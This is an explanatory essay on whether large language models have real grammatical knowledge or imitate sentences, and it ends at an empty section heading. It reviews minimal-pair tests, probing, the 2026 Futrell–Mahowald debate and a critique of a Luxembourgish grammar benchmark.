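# Do large language models know grammar or imitate sentences? The evidence from translation and grammar tests

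## What would it mean for a language model to know a grammar?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue a piece of writing by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to write, summarise and translate. A grammar is the set of rules that speakers of a language follow to build words and arrange them into sentences. Developers don't write these rules into a language model, so any grasp of grammar it has comes from the text it was trained on.

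Large language models usually produce fluent text, at least in widely written languages, but researchers disagree about how they do it. The models may have structural knowledge, meaning information about how the parts of a sentence fit together that is general enough to apply to new words and sentences. Or they may rely on surface imitation, reproducing memorised word patterns or matched translations without any such information. Researchers disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "knowing a grammar" means, because the phrase covers several abilities, and a model could have some without the others.

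### From the next token to the whole sentence

A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of experiments on English models, Chang and Bergen (2023) give the example "This is preposterous!", which a model might split into six tokens, three of them the pieces "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The pieces need not match the parts a linguist would find in the word. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".

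In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The training procedure compares this estimate with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the correct token would receive a higher probability in the same context. The procedure repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. It never labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, but it favours grammar indirectly, because a model that has picked up the rules of a language predicts its next words better than one that has not.

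Predicting one token at a time is enough to give a probability to a whole sentence. The model takes the probability of the first token, multiplies it by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The result is the sentence's string probability. It is always tiny, so in practice researchers add the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying the factors.

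A minimal pair is two sentences that differ by one small change that makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The two are identical up to "cabinets", so a model gives them the same probability up to that point. If it then gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" a probability of 0.05 (invented figures), the grammatical version is four times as probable through the verb, and only the words after the verb can change that ratio. Outside minimal pairs, a string's probability is a poor guide to grammar because it also depends on how common the words are and how likely anyone is to want to express the message.

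### Words, phrases and agreement

The two parts of grammar that matter here are morphology and syntax. Morphology is how words are built. English adds "-s" to "key" for the plural, and Finnish adds "-ssa" to "talo" (house) to get "talossa", "in the house". The Finnish ending has a second form, "-ssä", for words with a different set of vowels, so "in the forest" is "metsässä", and "talossä" is a mistake. Syntax is how words are arranged into phrases and sentences. Agreement involves both, because the position of one word in the sentence determines the form of another.

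In "the key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb must match its subject, "key", in number. A speaker who matched the verb to the nearest noun, the plural "cabinets", would say "are". "Match the nearest noun" is a linear rule, meaning that it refers only to the order of the words. Another linear rule, "match the first noun", gives the right answer here but fails on "under the cabinets the key is rusting", where the first noun is "cabinets" but the verb is singular.

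A hierarchical rule, one stated over phrases within phrases, works in both sentences. "To the cabinets" is a phrase inside the larger phrase "the key to the cabinets", which is the subject. The verb agrees with the subject's main noun, "key", wherever that noun stands. The smaller phrase can grow without limit ("the key to the cabinets in the offices of the managers") and the verb stays singular. Researchers call a misleading noun such as "cabinets" an attractor, and they put attractors in their test sentences so that a model following the nearest noun will get the verb wrong.

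Translation also depends on grammatical structure. English "the red house" is French "la maison rouge", with the colour after the noun. A French speaker would reject the word-for-word translation, "la rouge maison". The whole adjective phrase moves past the noun, however many words it has, so swapping the last two words would fail for "the completely red house", which is "la maison complètement rouge". Some adjectives stay before the noun, as in "la grande maison" ("the big house"). Articles and adjectives also agree with the noun in gender. "Maison" is feminine, so the article is "la" rather than "le", and a green house is "verte" while a green book is "vert".

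Correctly translating "the red house" as "la maison rouge" does not show that a machine knows French grammar, because the phrase is common and the machine could simply have stored it with its English equivalent. Better tests use phrases it could not have stored, such as unusual combinations, long phrases and phrases with invented nouns.

### Chomsky's distinctions and their later use

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of the language and "performance" for its use in actual situations. Real speech is full of false starts, slips and changes of plan, even when the speaker knows the rules. The linguist has to infer the underlying system of rules from this imperfect speech.

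The same distinction separates a grammatical sentence from an acceptable one. "The key that the man who the guard saw lost is rusty" follows the rules of English, but most readers find it hard to understand. Chomsky attributes this difficulty to the limits of human memory rather than to the grammar.

It is unclear how the distinction between competence and performance applies to a language model. The text that a model learns from is itself a record of performance. A model does not get tired or distracted, but it may fail because a tester worded the question badly or gave it less help than human subjects received. Millière suggests that the closest analogue to a human performance error is a case where several mechanisms inside a model compete to control the output, so that a capacity the model has does not always show. This seems reasonable, but it makes competence hard to establish from behaviour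 alone, since a model may answer wrongly despite having the ability, or answer correctly by using a shortcut.

Chomsky's other distinction is between deep and surface structure. In his 1965 theory, the syntax of a language gives every sentence a deep structure, which determines how it is interpreted, and a surface structure, which determines how it sounds. A standard illustration is the pair "Mary is eager to please" and "Mary is easy to please". The two sentences have the same arrangement on the surface but different deep structures, because Mary does the pleasing in the first and other people please Mary in the second. Deep structure in this sense is part of syntax, not the meaning itself, and Chomsky's theory from the mid-1990s does without it.

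Present-day researchers use "deep" more loosely. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, cite Chomsky for the distinction but use "deep structure" for the core meaning of a question and "surface structure" for its wording. In "What is 50 times 20?", the deep structure is the numbers and the multiplication, and the surface structure is the form of the question. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Grasp The Grammar?*, use "deep grammatical competence" to mean roughly a command of grammar that goes beyond translating well. So two papers that both say a model lacks "deep" understanding may mean different things.

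### Four things that "knowing a grammar" can mean

In the plainest sense, knowing a grammar means producing well-formed sentences. Models have done this in English for some time. Millière wrote in 2024 that GPT-3 and GPT-4 hardly ever make grammatical mistakes. According to *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark covering 30 languages, by August 2026 a model could write a Finnish paragraph that reads like a native speaker's.

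In a second sense, knowing a grammar means being able to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Researchers test this either by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences in a minimal pair (two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical) or by asking the model directly, which gives a prompted judgement.

Knowing a grammar can also mean being able to state or apply an explicit rule. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) contains an example of such a test, a prompt that describes two invented languages. Language A puts the verb last and marks the past with "-qw", the present with "-jx" and the future with "-kz". Language B puts the verb in the middle and uses the same three endings for different tenses, with "-qw" marking the future. If a model translates a future verb from A into B and copies the ending, it will put the verb in the present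 tense. The model can't rely on memorized sentences, because nobody has written in these languages before. But the prompt also includes a worked example, so a correct answer might come partly from the example as well as from the rules.

In the last sense, a model knows a grammar if it represents sentence structure internally and that representation affects what it produces. Researchers look for the representation with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether the subject is singular, from the model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

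People can have one of these abilities without the others. A tourist with a good phrasebook can produce perfect sentences in a language but miss every error in someone else's. Native speakers produce and judge sentences without being able to state the rules, and Chomsky held that they may not even be able to become aware of them. A machine could also have some of these abilities and lack others. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, imagine a model whose training data never included the word "grammatical". It would have the same underlying knowledge of structure as similar models but could not answer the question "Is this sentence grammatical?"

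Actual models show such gaps too, but the translation scores used as evidence need careful reading. An overlap score such as BLEU or chrF++ compares a machine's translation with a reference translation by a human or a trusted system, and counts the sequences of words (BLEU) or of characters and words (chrF++) that the two share. If the reference is "la maison rouge", the ungrammatical "les maison rouge" shares two of its three words and one of its two word pairs. The correct paraphrase "la demeure rouge" also shares two words but no word pair, so it scores lower. Burkert and colleagues point out that such scores penalise valid paraphrases. An overlap score thus measures resemblance to one particular translation, and grammatical errors lower it only when they break up shared sequences.

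Li and colleagues tested models on Luxembourgish, a language with little text available for training. On a BLEU-type measure of translation into Luxembourgish, a 2024 Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 1.7 out of 100, and one from the same year with 70 billion scored 26.5. Yet when shown a minimal pair and asked which sentence was acceptable, both models chose correctly 51% of the time, about what guessing would give. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 61% on the same task, and 94% when it had to pick which of two grammar descriptions fitted a sentence. So GPT-5 was much better at matching a sentence to a rule than at noticing a broken rule. However, the researchers used GPT-5 to generate the test sentences, and flaws in them could have lowered the scores.

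In 2026, Burkert and colleagues found a similar gap across 53 models. Models that translated competently did little better than chance at spotting grammatical errors, and mostly erred by accepting bad sentences, such as Finnish ones with the wrong vowels in a suffix. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark's linguists had deliberately kept the items that were hardest for current models, so the score reflects performance on difficult cases and is weak evidence about ordinary sentences.

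A model's knowledge of grammar in the internal sense can also differ from its ability to judge sentences. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters to recover which word in a sentence depends on which. They then measured how often each model gave the higher string probability to the grammatical sentence in English minimal pairs. Across the models, the probes' accuracy in recovering sentence structure did not predict the models' accuracy on the pairs. On some especially hard pairs, they also checked whether the probe had found the one link that mattered, such as the link from subject to verb. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40 to 60% of items. Either the models hold structural information that they do not use when they score a sentence, or the probes pick up something other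 than what the models use.

To decide between those readings, researchers have to change a model's internal state and observe the output. Giulianelli and colleagues did this in a 2018 experiment that Millière describes. They used a probe to find where a recurrent network, a type of model since replaced by the transformer, stored whether the subject was singular or plural. When the network was about to choose the wrong verb form, they shifted the activity there towards the correct number, and the network's verb agreement improved. Other groups have since made similar interventions on transformers.

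## What are the rival accounts, and what does each predict?

Linguists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether statistics on sentences could ever amount to knowledge of a grammar. The fullest recent exchange appeared in 2026, when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published an article by the language scientists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald with 25 commentaries and the pair's response. Some commentators think language models are useless for linguistics, while others think the models have obviously learned language.

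### Surface imitation

The oldest argument for surface imitation is Chomsky's. *Syntactic Structures* (1957) compares "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers accept only the first as a sentence. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of them, had ever occurred in English. On that assumption, a statistical model would have to treat both as equally "remote" from the language, so he concluded that what speakers know cannot be statistical.

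Chomsky's objections have partly held up, since a probable string can be ungrammatical and an improbable one grammatical. Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic syntax*, lists among them the point that "New York" occurs more often than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons that have nothing to do with language. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

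Chomsky was wrong, however, that no statistical model could separate his two strings. In *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000), Pereira fitted a simple model to newspaper text and found that it made the scrambled string about 200,000 times less probable than the original. A model can do this without any of the word pairs appearing in its training text if it groups words that appear in similar contexts. Adjectives often come before nouns in newspapers, so such a model gives "green ideas" a higher probability than "ideas green".

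Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, explains that the two strings get the same probability only if a model counts whole sentences and gives zero probability to any sentence it has not met, which no working language model does. Hao reads Chomsky more charitably, as attacking any theory of learning that does not explain how learners get from the sentences they have heard to new ones. On that reading Chomsky was right, but his argument does not apply to modern language models, which all generalise in some way. It leaves open whether they generalise as a grammar would.

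The best-known modern slogan for surface imitation is "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as stitching together pieces of text from its training data, based on how likely the pieces are to combine and without reference to meaning. In 2025, Bender and Alex Hanna wrote that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent" (quoted in Lupyan 2025, *Large language models have learned to use language*). This is mainly a claim about meaning. A model without understanding could still have excellent grammar, and only the idea that it stitches text together implies that it has no grammar.

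Memorisation is possible. Lampinen (2026) mentions a 61-word sentence that appears more than 60,000 times in a standard training corpus. Simple shortcuts also work better than one might expect. Futrell and Mahowald concede that a model that only counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of English minimal pairs.

*Non-native speakers of English or ChatGPT* (2024) cites Chomsky's 1975 argument that a grammar divides strings sharply into grammatical and ungrammatical, while a statistical approach only orders them from more to less probable. The linguist Roni Katzir took up this point in 2023 in reply to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who had claimed that large language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Katzir argued that people can recognise a sentence as odd but correct, whereas the models do not separate what is correct from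 what is likely.

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) give the most uncompromising version in *Large language models are not about natural language*, one of the 25 commentaries. They hold that human language is a computation in the mind that builds phrases within phrases, that these structures determine meaning, and that the words a speaker utters are only the output. Language models analyse "externalized strings of words", so they see the models as descendants of Andrei Markov's 1913 study of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They argue that more data would not help, and that a model "in its current probabilistic form" may look as if it has language but can never have it.

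### Semantic imitation

A model might also get the meaning right and the grammar wrong. The Finnish mistake "talossä" (for "talossa", "in the house") would confuse nobody, so a foreigner who only wanted to be understood could go on making it for years. A language model that relied on semantic imitation could keep making such mistakes too. This is most plausible for low-resource languages, where a model may have been trained on enough text to learn what the words mean but too little to learn every ending.

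Li and colleagues reach this conclusion from their Luxembourgish tests. They credit the good overall results of larger models to "semantic strength" and find the same models weak in morphology and syntax. *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* (2025) is consistent with this. On Luxembourgish exams for human learners, models did best on vocabulary in almost every case and worst on grammar, and the large models had most trouble with adjectives, past tenses and cases. Semantic imitation predicts this gap, but a model that was learning the rules and had seen too little Luxembourgish to finish would show it too. The gap therefore does not show that the models rely on meaning instead of form.

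A test of Quebec French gave the opposite result. In *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a set of French minimal pairs, models did best on formal rules. One rule governs the choice between "manger" (to eat) and "mangé" (eaten), which sound alike, so a writer has to work out the spelling from the syntax. Another is that a question word cannot stand for something inside a "because" clause, which makes "What did Anna leave because Ben broke?" ungrammatical. Many of the leading models, including Google's Gemma-2-9b (2024), beat the human participants by 20% or more on rules like these. The models fell furthest behind people on word meaning and on sentences that leave a preposition without its noun.

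Semantic imitation predicts the reverse, at least for word meaning. French has far more text than Luxembourgish, so the account may still describe models in languages they have seen little of. The benchmark's developers attribute the failures to a reliance on surface regularities, which is the rival explanation.

### Learned structure

Futrell and Mahowald hold that language models have learned a good deal of real grammatical structure and that linguists should study how, though they don't think models replace linguistic theory. Part of their case is historical. In 2011 an advanced neural model produced text like "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests", which its developers called surprisingly good. That same year, Chomsky and colleagues doubted that networks of that type could do much better than a model that uses only the previous word. By 2016 such networks were beginning to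 show subject–verb agreement, and today's models write pages of grammatical prose.

Fluent prose could come from imitation, so they also cite experiments that control a model's training data. In one, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained neural models on English-like text in which the subject and verb were always next to each other. Matching the verb to the nearest noun therefore fit the text as well as matching it to the subject. The models preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are", although the training text contained no sentences of that kind.

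Why, then, do so many linguists think this impossible? In their response to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald reconstruct the sceptics' reasoning in four steps and name it the "String Statistics Strawman":

1. A language is a formal system that builds its grammatical sentences out of structural representations.
2. Like the Markov models of the past, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words, language models are statistical and learn from surface strings.
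3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of surface strings are not enough to characterise such a system.
4. So language models do not model language in this sense.

They reject the conclusion because it runs together what a system learns from and what it can represent.

### Does "trained on strings" mean "represents only strings"?

A Markov model predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. To choose "are" over "is" in "the keys to the cabinet are", it needs a window of five words, counting the verb. Whatever window its designer picks, a long enough phrase between subject and verb will exceed it. Changing the training text would not remove this limit, because it comes from the model's design. A transformer also learns from strings, but it can draw on thousands of earlier words at once, so the limit does not automatically apply to it.

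The inference also fails for people. Futrell and Mahowald point out that children learn to talk from sound, yet nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. A follower of Chomsky would answer that children bring much of the structure with them rather than finding it in the sound. That is a serious answer, but it moves the dispute from the training data to what the learner starts with, and a network can also start with some structure. In his commentary, McCoy (2026) describes networks that were first trained on many artificial languages generated from a linguistic theory of the syllable. They could then learn a new language's syllable patterns from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. The experiment shows that a neural network can implement a formal theory, but McCoy leaves open whether ordinary language models do.

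Bolhuis and colleagues put most weight on the word "probabilistic", which they set against the building of hierarchical structure. The two are compatible, as a toy grammar shows. Let a noun phrase consist either of "the" and a noun, with probability 0.7, or of a noun phrase, the word "near" and another noun phrase, with probability 0.3. Let the noun be "key" or "door" with equal chances. Then:

P("the key") = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

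P("the key near the door") = 0.3 × 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.037

This grammar, called a probabilistic context-free grammar, assigns probabilities to strings, as a language model does. It is also hierarchical, because a noun phrase can contain other noun phrases without limit. Futrell and Mahowald cite this type of grammar in arguing against Bolhuis and colleagues.

So the claim that a probabilistic model can *never* have a grammar fails. The claim that present models lack one could still be true, because it doesn't depend on the faulty inference. Murphy and colleagues (2026) base part of their commentary on tests in which models misjudged sentences, and Futrell and Mahowald dispute in reply whether those tests are fair. Both sides of this exchange treat whether present models have a grammar as an experimental question.

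Murphy and colleagues also argue that neural networks can approximate almost any pattern, so their success with language is uninformative. Futrell and Mahowald compare this argument to the complaint that Ptolemy's astronomy could reproduce any planet's path by adding more circles. The objection is a strong one against treating a model as an explanation of language. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot represent structure, since a network flexible enough to fit any pattern could fit a hierarchical one.

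Futrell and Mahowald accept that a model's internal analysis of a sentence can be wrong and that models do not always extend a pattern as people would. They also note that most of the evidence comes from English.

### Partial, graded and pattern-based knowledge

Other commentators agree that the models have learned something real but describe it differently. Lupyan, a psychologist, is as confident of this as Futrell and Mahowald, but takes the knowledge to be the ability to use language. A five-year-old speaks well without being able to diagram a sentence or explain why one is ungrammatical, so Lupyan sees no reason to demand either from a machine.

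Lupyan also reports that the ability to judge grammar apart from meaning seems to develop late in training. Researchers can infer whether a sentence is grammatical from the probabilities of a base model (one that has only had pre-training), but such a model appears unable to give explicit judgements. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, base models could produce implausible sentences such as "A cat barks at the dog" but struggled to produce ungrammatical ones on purpose. The ability appeared after a little further training (fine-tuning) on a small set of instructions and answers, although these contained no grammaticality judgements.

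Capone and Lenci (2026) are more skeptical about language models. They see a language as a system that pairs forms with meanings, and a language model as a model of only the sequence of forms. It picks up meaning to the extent that meaning shows in which words occur together. They write that engineers could learn about flight from aeroplanes because aeroplanes really fly, whereas language models do not yet do everything speakers do. Their account is nearly the reverse of semantic imitation, since it holds that models capture form better than meaning.

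Usage-based linguists think of human grammar as a large stock of patterns, shaped by how often people use them, and not as a set of purely abstract rules. A learner extends these patterns by analogy. Someone who hears an invented adjective "plorid" might form the noun "ploridity" because "rigid" gives "rigidity" and "humid" gives "humidity", without any rule about "-ity". Bunzeck and colleagues (2026), who take this view of human grammar, accept that language models are good at finding recurrent patterns, though they think that learning without conversation leaves out most of what language is for. They cite a 2025 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that models generalise by analogy when they form nouns in "-ity" and "-ness" from invented adjectives. If models work like this, they should do well on new words that resemble familiar ones and worse on words that resemble them less.

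Millière's 2024 review found growing but tentative evidence that models learn hierarchical syntax. In a 2026 commentary, he proposes a sharper test. Researchers would write down a procedure that a model might be following, such as finding the subject, noting its number, and choosing the verb form to match. They would then look for the part of the model's internal state that corresponds to the subject's number. Using a technique called activation patching, they would run the model on a sentence with a singular subject and replace that part with its counterpart from a sentence with a plural subject. If the verb turns plural, and keeps doing so across many sentences unlike the training text, the model probably follows the procedure. Millière adds that the correspondence must be simple, because a complicated enough mapping can make any network appear to run any procedure. Futrell and Mahowald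 welcome the method but expect less clear-cut answers, since the computations in both brains and networks are approximate.

### Knowing a grammar and explaining the human mind

Much of the debate in the journal is about a different question, whether language models are good theories of human language. Someone could answer no and still think that the models know grammar.

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) argues that they are not. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, Resnik distinguishes the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure, and finds language models poor stand-ins for people in all three respects. Success at the same task does not imply the same method. For example, sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik then imagines two aliens who arrive on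 Earth, read nearly everything ever written and within a year become superb conversationalists, and sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply that they would still want to study the aliens. The story also bears on whether language models know grammar, because the aliens know English however their brains work.

Researchers have long disputed whether models learn "impossible languages" as easily as real ones. These are invented languages whose rules no human language has, such as rules that depend on counting words. Bolhuis and colleagues say that children cannot acquire such rules and that models learn them as easily as English. In 2024 Kallini, Futrell, Mahowald and colleagues trained models on English and on altered versions of it, and found every altered version harder to learn. Bowers and Mitchell (2026) reply that several were almost as easy as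 English, and that the hardest had its words in random order, which leaves nothing to learn. Both descriptions can be true, and the sides differ mostly over how large a gap in difficulty would count as human-like. A model that learned backwards English as easily as ordinary English could still have learned ordinary English perfectly well. Its learning would differ from a child's, which matters for theories of the human mind.

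### Where the accounts part company

All of the accounts predict fluent translation of common sentences between major languages, so their predictions differ only on unfamiliar material. Minimal pairs have a similar weakness. Hao notes that a model can rank a pair correctly by judging the bad sentence less likely to appear in text, without concluding that it breaks a rule. Most grammatical sentences are more likely than their ungrammatical counterparts, so a high score on ordinary pairs fits nearly every account. The useful pairs are those in which the ungrammatical version has the more common sequence of words.

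Early findings on explicit rules conflict. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* found that when models used a grammar book to translate a language they didn't know, almost all of the improvement came from the book's example sentences. But *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) found that a model did use grammar explanations, until the sentences became complex.

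The accounts differ most sharply over sentences whose grammar describes an implausible event. "The mouse chased the cat" is a simple sentence about an unusual event. A translation in which the cat chases the mouse would suggest that the model relied on what usually happens between cats and mice, or on a familiar sequence of words, rather than on the structure of the sentence.

| Evidence | Surface imitation | Semantic imitation | Learned structure | Partial or pattern-based knowledge |
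|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Good near sentences in the training text; breaks down on new words and combinations | Right meaning with wrong endings and agreement, above all in low-resource languages | Right word order and agreement, even with invented words | Good on common patterns, worse on rare ones |
| Use of a stated rule | Copies the examples and gains little from an explanation alone | Takes word meanings from a grammar book and neglects its rules of form | Applies the rule to new words, even without a matching example | Applies simple rules and fails as they combine |
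| Minimal pairs | Correct when the grammatical sentence has the commoner word sequence, wrong when it does not | Correct when the error disturbs the meaning, near chance when it affects only form | Correct even with attractors, rare words and nonsense | Accuracy varies with the construction and its frequency |
| Internal representations | Traces of words and their neighbours; no general feature for, say, "subject" | Information on who did what to whom, with little on grammatical form | General features, such as the subject's number, that change the output when researchers patch them | Features that control the output in some constructions only |
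| Grammar and meaning in conflict | Follows the commoner wording | Follows the more plausible meaning | Follows the grammar | Follows the grammar in frequent constructions, plausibility or wording in rare ones |

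## Does good translation show that a model knows the grammar?

If translating into a language required knowing its grammar, the models that translate best should also do best on grammar tests. Li and colleagues tested this for Luxembourgish in a study released in October 2025 and presented at a conference in May 2026. They found only a weak link and concluded that the models mostly imitate sentences. Their data are too limited to support that conclusion, and in one respect seem to contradict it.

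### From a grammar book to a test

The researchers used software to extract the text and tables from a 2023 reference grammar by the linguist Peter Gilles. GPT-5 then wrote a short description of each grammar point it found in the parts on morphology and syntax, 673 in all. For each point it wrote roughly three English sentences with Luxembourgish translations that had to use the point, which made 2,040 pairs. GPT-5 also scored its own translations and judged whether each sentence showed the intended point, and pairs that failed were dropped. It then wrote ungrammatical counterparts for the remaining examples to form the minimal pairs.

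One of the sentences begins "De klengen Hond, dee nieft eisem Gaart wunnt" ("The small dog that lives next to our garden"). GPT-5 wrote it to illustrate case, the marking that shows whether a noun is the subject or an object of the verb. Luxembourgish nouns no longer change form for case, so the article and the adjective show it instead.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 and 12 open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 1 to 80 billion parameters. The newest dates from September 2025, so the results describe models that are now more than a year old. Each model did four grammar tasks:

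1. Given a sentence and its English translation, choose which of two grammar descriptions fits it.
2. Given a grammar description, identify the sentences that show it.
3. Given a passage of two sentences and four descriptions, choose the two that the passage shows.
4. Given a minimal pair and a description of the relevant rule, choose the grammatical sentence.

The models also translated 3,352 sentences from English into Luxembourgish. These were GPT-5's 2,040 examples, 1,012 short sentences from FLORES-200 (a public collection of human-checked translations) and 300 long sentences from the web. The table gives the scores of seven of the 13 models. BLEU scores are out of 100.

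| Model | BLEU | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 (minimal pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters (2024) | 1.7 | 88% | 59% | 43% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion (2024) | 26.5 | 88% | 95% | 84% | 51% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion (2025) | 23.1 | 87% | 95% | 85% | 54% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion (2025) | 17.9 | 88% | 95% | 87% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct, 80 billion (2025) | 19.2 | 92% | 95% | 88% | 57% |
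| Qwen3-Next Thinking, 80 billion (2025) | 18.5 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39.3 | 94% | 95% | 91% | 61% |

The two Llama models are the researchers' clearest evidence. The larger one translates much better than the smaller one but does no better on the minimal pairs. Li and colleagues concede that the models have some grammatical understanding, which they think comes from reading a lot, as it does in people. But they write that "semantic-level sentence production and imitation" dominate the models' behaviour, and that the models don't check forms rigorously.

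### How weak is the link?

Calculated from the scores that Li and colleagues report for their 13 models, the correlation between BLEU and minimal-pair accuracy is about 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect straight line. Without GPT-5, which scores highest on both, it is still about 0.60. Most researchers would call the first figure strong and the second at least moderate, not weak.

Neither figure is precise. With 13 models, a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9 could easily have produced 0.77. The models also come from only four developers, and versions of the same model share much of their training, so the study has fewer than 13 independent observations. It can't establish whether the link is weak or strong.

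The minimal-pair scores are all notably low. Twelve of the 13 models scored between 47% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. A correlation doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on whether the models that translate better also score higher on minimal pairs.

The other three tasks have the opposite problem. Seven models, from all four developers, scored exactly 95% on Task 2. The most likely reason such different models got the same score is that the remaining 5% of the items have no clear answer or are marked with a wrong one. Scores this close to a ceiling cannot separate good models from very good ones. Matching a description to a sentence may also take little grammar. If the description quotes the articles "de" and "dem", a model can look for those words in the sentence.

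So the argument for imitation rests almost entirely on Task 4, and on whether its near-chance scores reflect the models or the sentence pairs.

### Could the sentence pairs be at fault?

Li and colleagues report no human score on the minimal pairs. The models' scores of 50 to 60% would be strong evidence that they don't know the grammar if educated Luxembourgers scored 98%, but very weak evidence if those speakers scored 65%.

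In the study's human check, local volunteers reviewed between 50 and 100 of the generated sentences and confirmed that 98% contained the intended grammar point. This does not establish that the sentences were otherwise correct, and the check did not cover the ungrammatical versions. An "error" that GPT-5 introduced on request might be a permissible variant, or might break a different rule from the one in the description.

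Some of the supposedly correct sentences contained errors. Luxembourgish has a spelling rule, the Eifeler Regel, by which many words lose a final "n" before most consonants. In "de klengen Hond", the article "den" becomes "de" before "k", while "klengen" keeps its "n" before "H". The researchers found that 32% of the generated sentences broke this rule, but still counted them as grammatical because they were not testing that rule. In a pair built from such a sentence, both versions may contain a mistake.

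The description that goes with the dog sentence, which Li and colleagues print as their sample, also appears to be wrong. It gives "de", "den" and "dem" as the masculine article for the subject, the direct object and the indirect object. But the masculine article is the same for subjects and direct objects, and the next sound determines whether it is "de" or "den" (the Eifeler Regel). Only "dem" is a separate case form. The description fits German ("der", "den", "dem") much better. If GPT-5 made an ungrammatical version of a sentence by swapping "de" and "den" to change the case, the resulting pair tested spelling rather than case.

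How much could flawed pairs explain? Suppose that a fraction f of the pairs have no right answer, because both sentences are acceptable or both are wrong. A perfect judge would get the other pairs right and half of these by luck:

accuracy = (1 − f) + f/2 = 1 − f/2

If f were 32%, a perfect judge would score 84%. For a perfect judge to score 61%, as GPT-5 did, f would have to be 78%. Pairs with the answers reversed lower the score more, so it would be enough for 39% of all pairs to be reversed. Either figure would mean a very bad test, so flawed pairs alone probably don't explain the results. More likely, the results reflect both flawed pairs and a real weakness in the models, but nobody can work out how much each contributes without a human score.

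A further difficulty is that GPT-5 checked its own examples. It judged 94% of them grammatical, which the researchers cite as evidence of the examples' quality, but it could pick the grammatical sentence in only 61% of the pairs. Its approval is therefore weak evidence unless something other than poor judgement explains the 61%, and the obvious alternative is that the pairs are bad.

Icelandic, another small language, has the same problem. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Fridriksdottir and colleagues examined the Icelandic tests that developers use. Tests that included unverified synthetic or machine-translated material commonly contained severely flawed items, which were likely to skew the results.

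The translation scores have a similar weakness. GPT-5 wrote both sides of 2,040 of the 3,352 translation pairs (61%). BLEU measures overlap with the reference translation, so on those pairs GPT-5 scored higher for resembling its own writing. Some of its lead in translation is therefore probably an artefact, and the correlation that excludes GPT-5 is safer than the one that includes it.

Li and colleagues also suggest that the models did badly on the pairs because they had to answer at once, without working through the problem in writing. This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, which is trained to reason before answering, scored 58%, and the ordinary version scored 57%. On the M-GATE benchmark, Burkert and colleagues found that turning on reasoning reliably improved translation but helped less with spotting errors, and made some models worse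 at it. Asking a model directly can also miss knowledge that would show in the probabilities it assigns to strings, which the Luxembourgish study did not measure.

Parts of the paper's text don't match its results table. Li and colleagues write that the Thinking model outperformed GPT-5 on most of the grammar tasks, but in the table it led on one by a single point, tied on two and trailed on the minimal pairs. They also write that only GPT-5 beat chance on the pairs, but the two large Qwen models also beat it, by several times the reported margin of error. These errors don't change the overall picture, but they weaken the paper's claim that reasoning improves grammar.

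### Do translation and grammar go together elsewhere?

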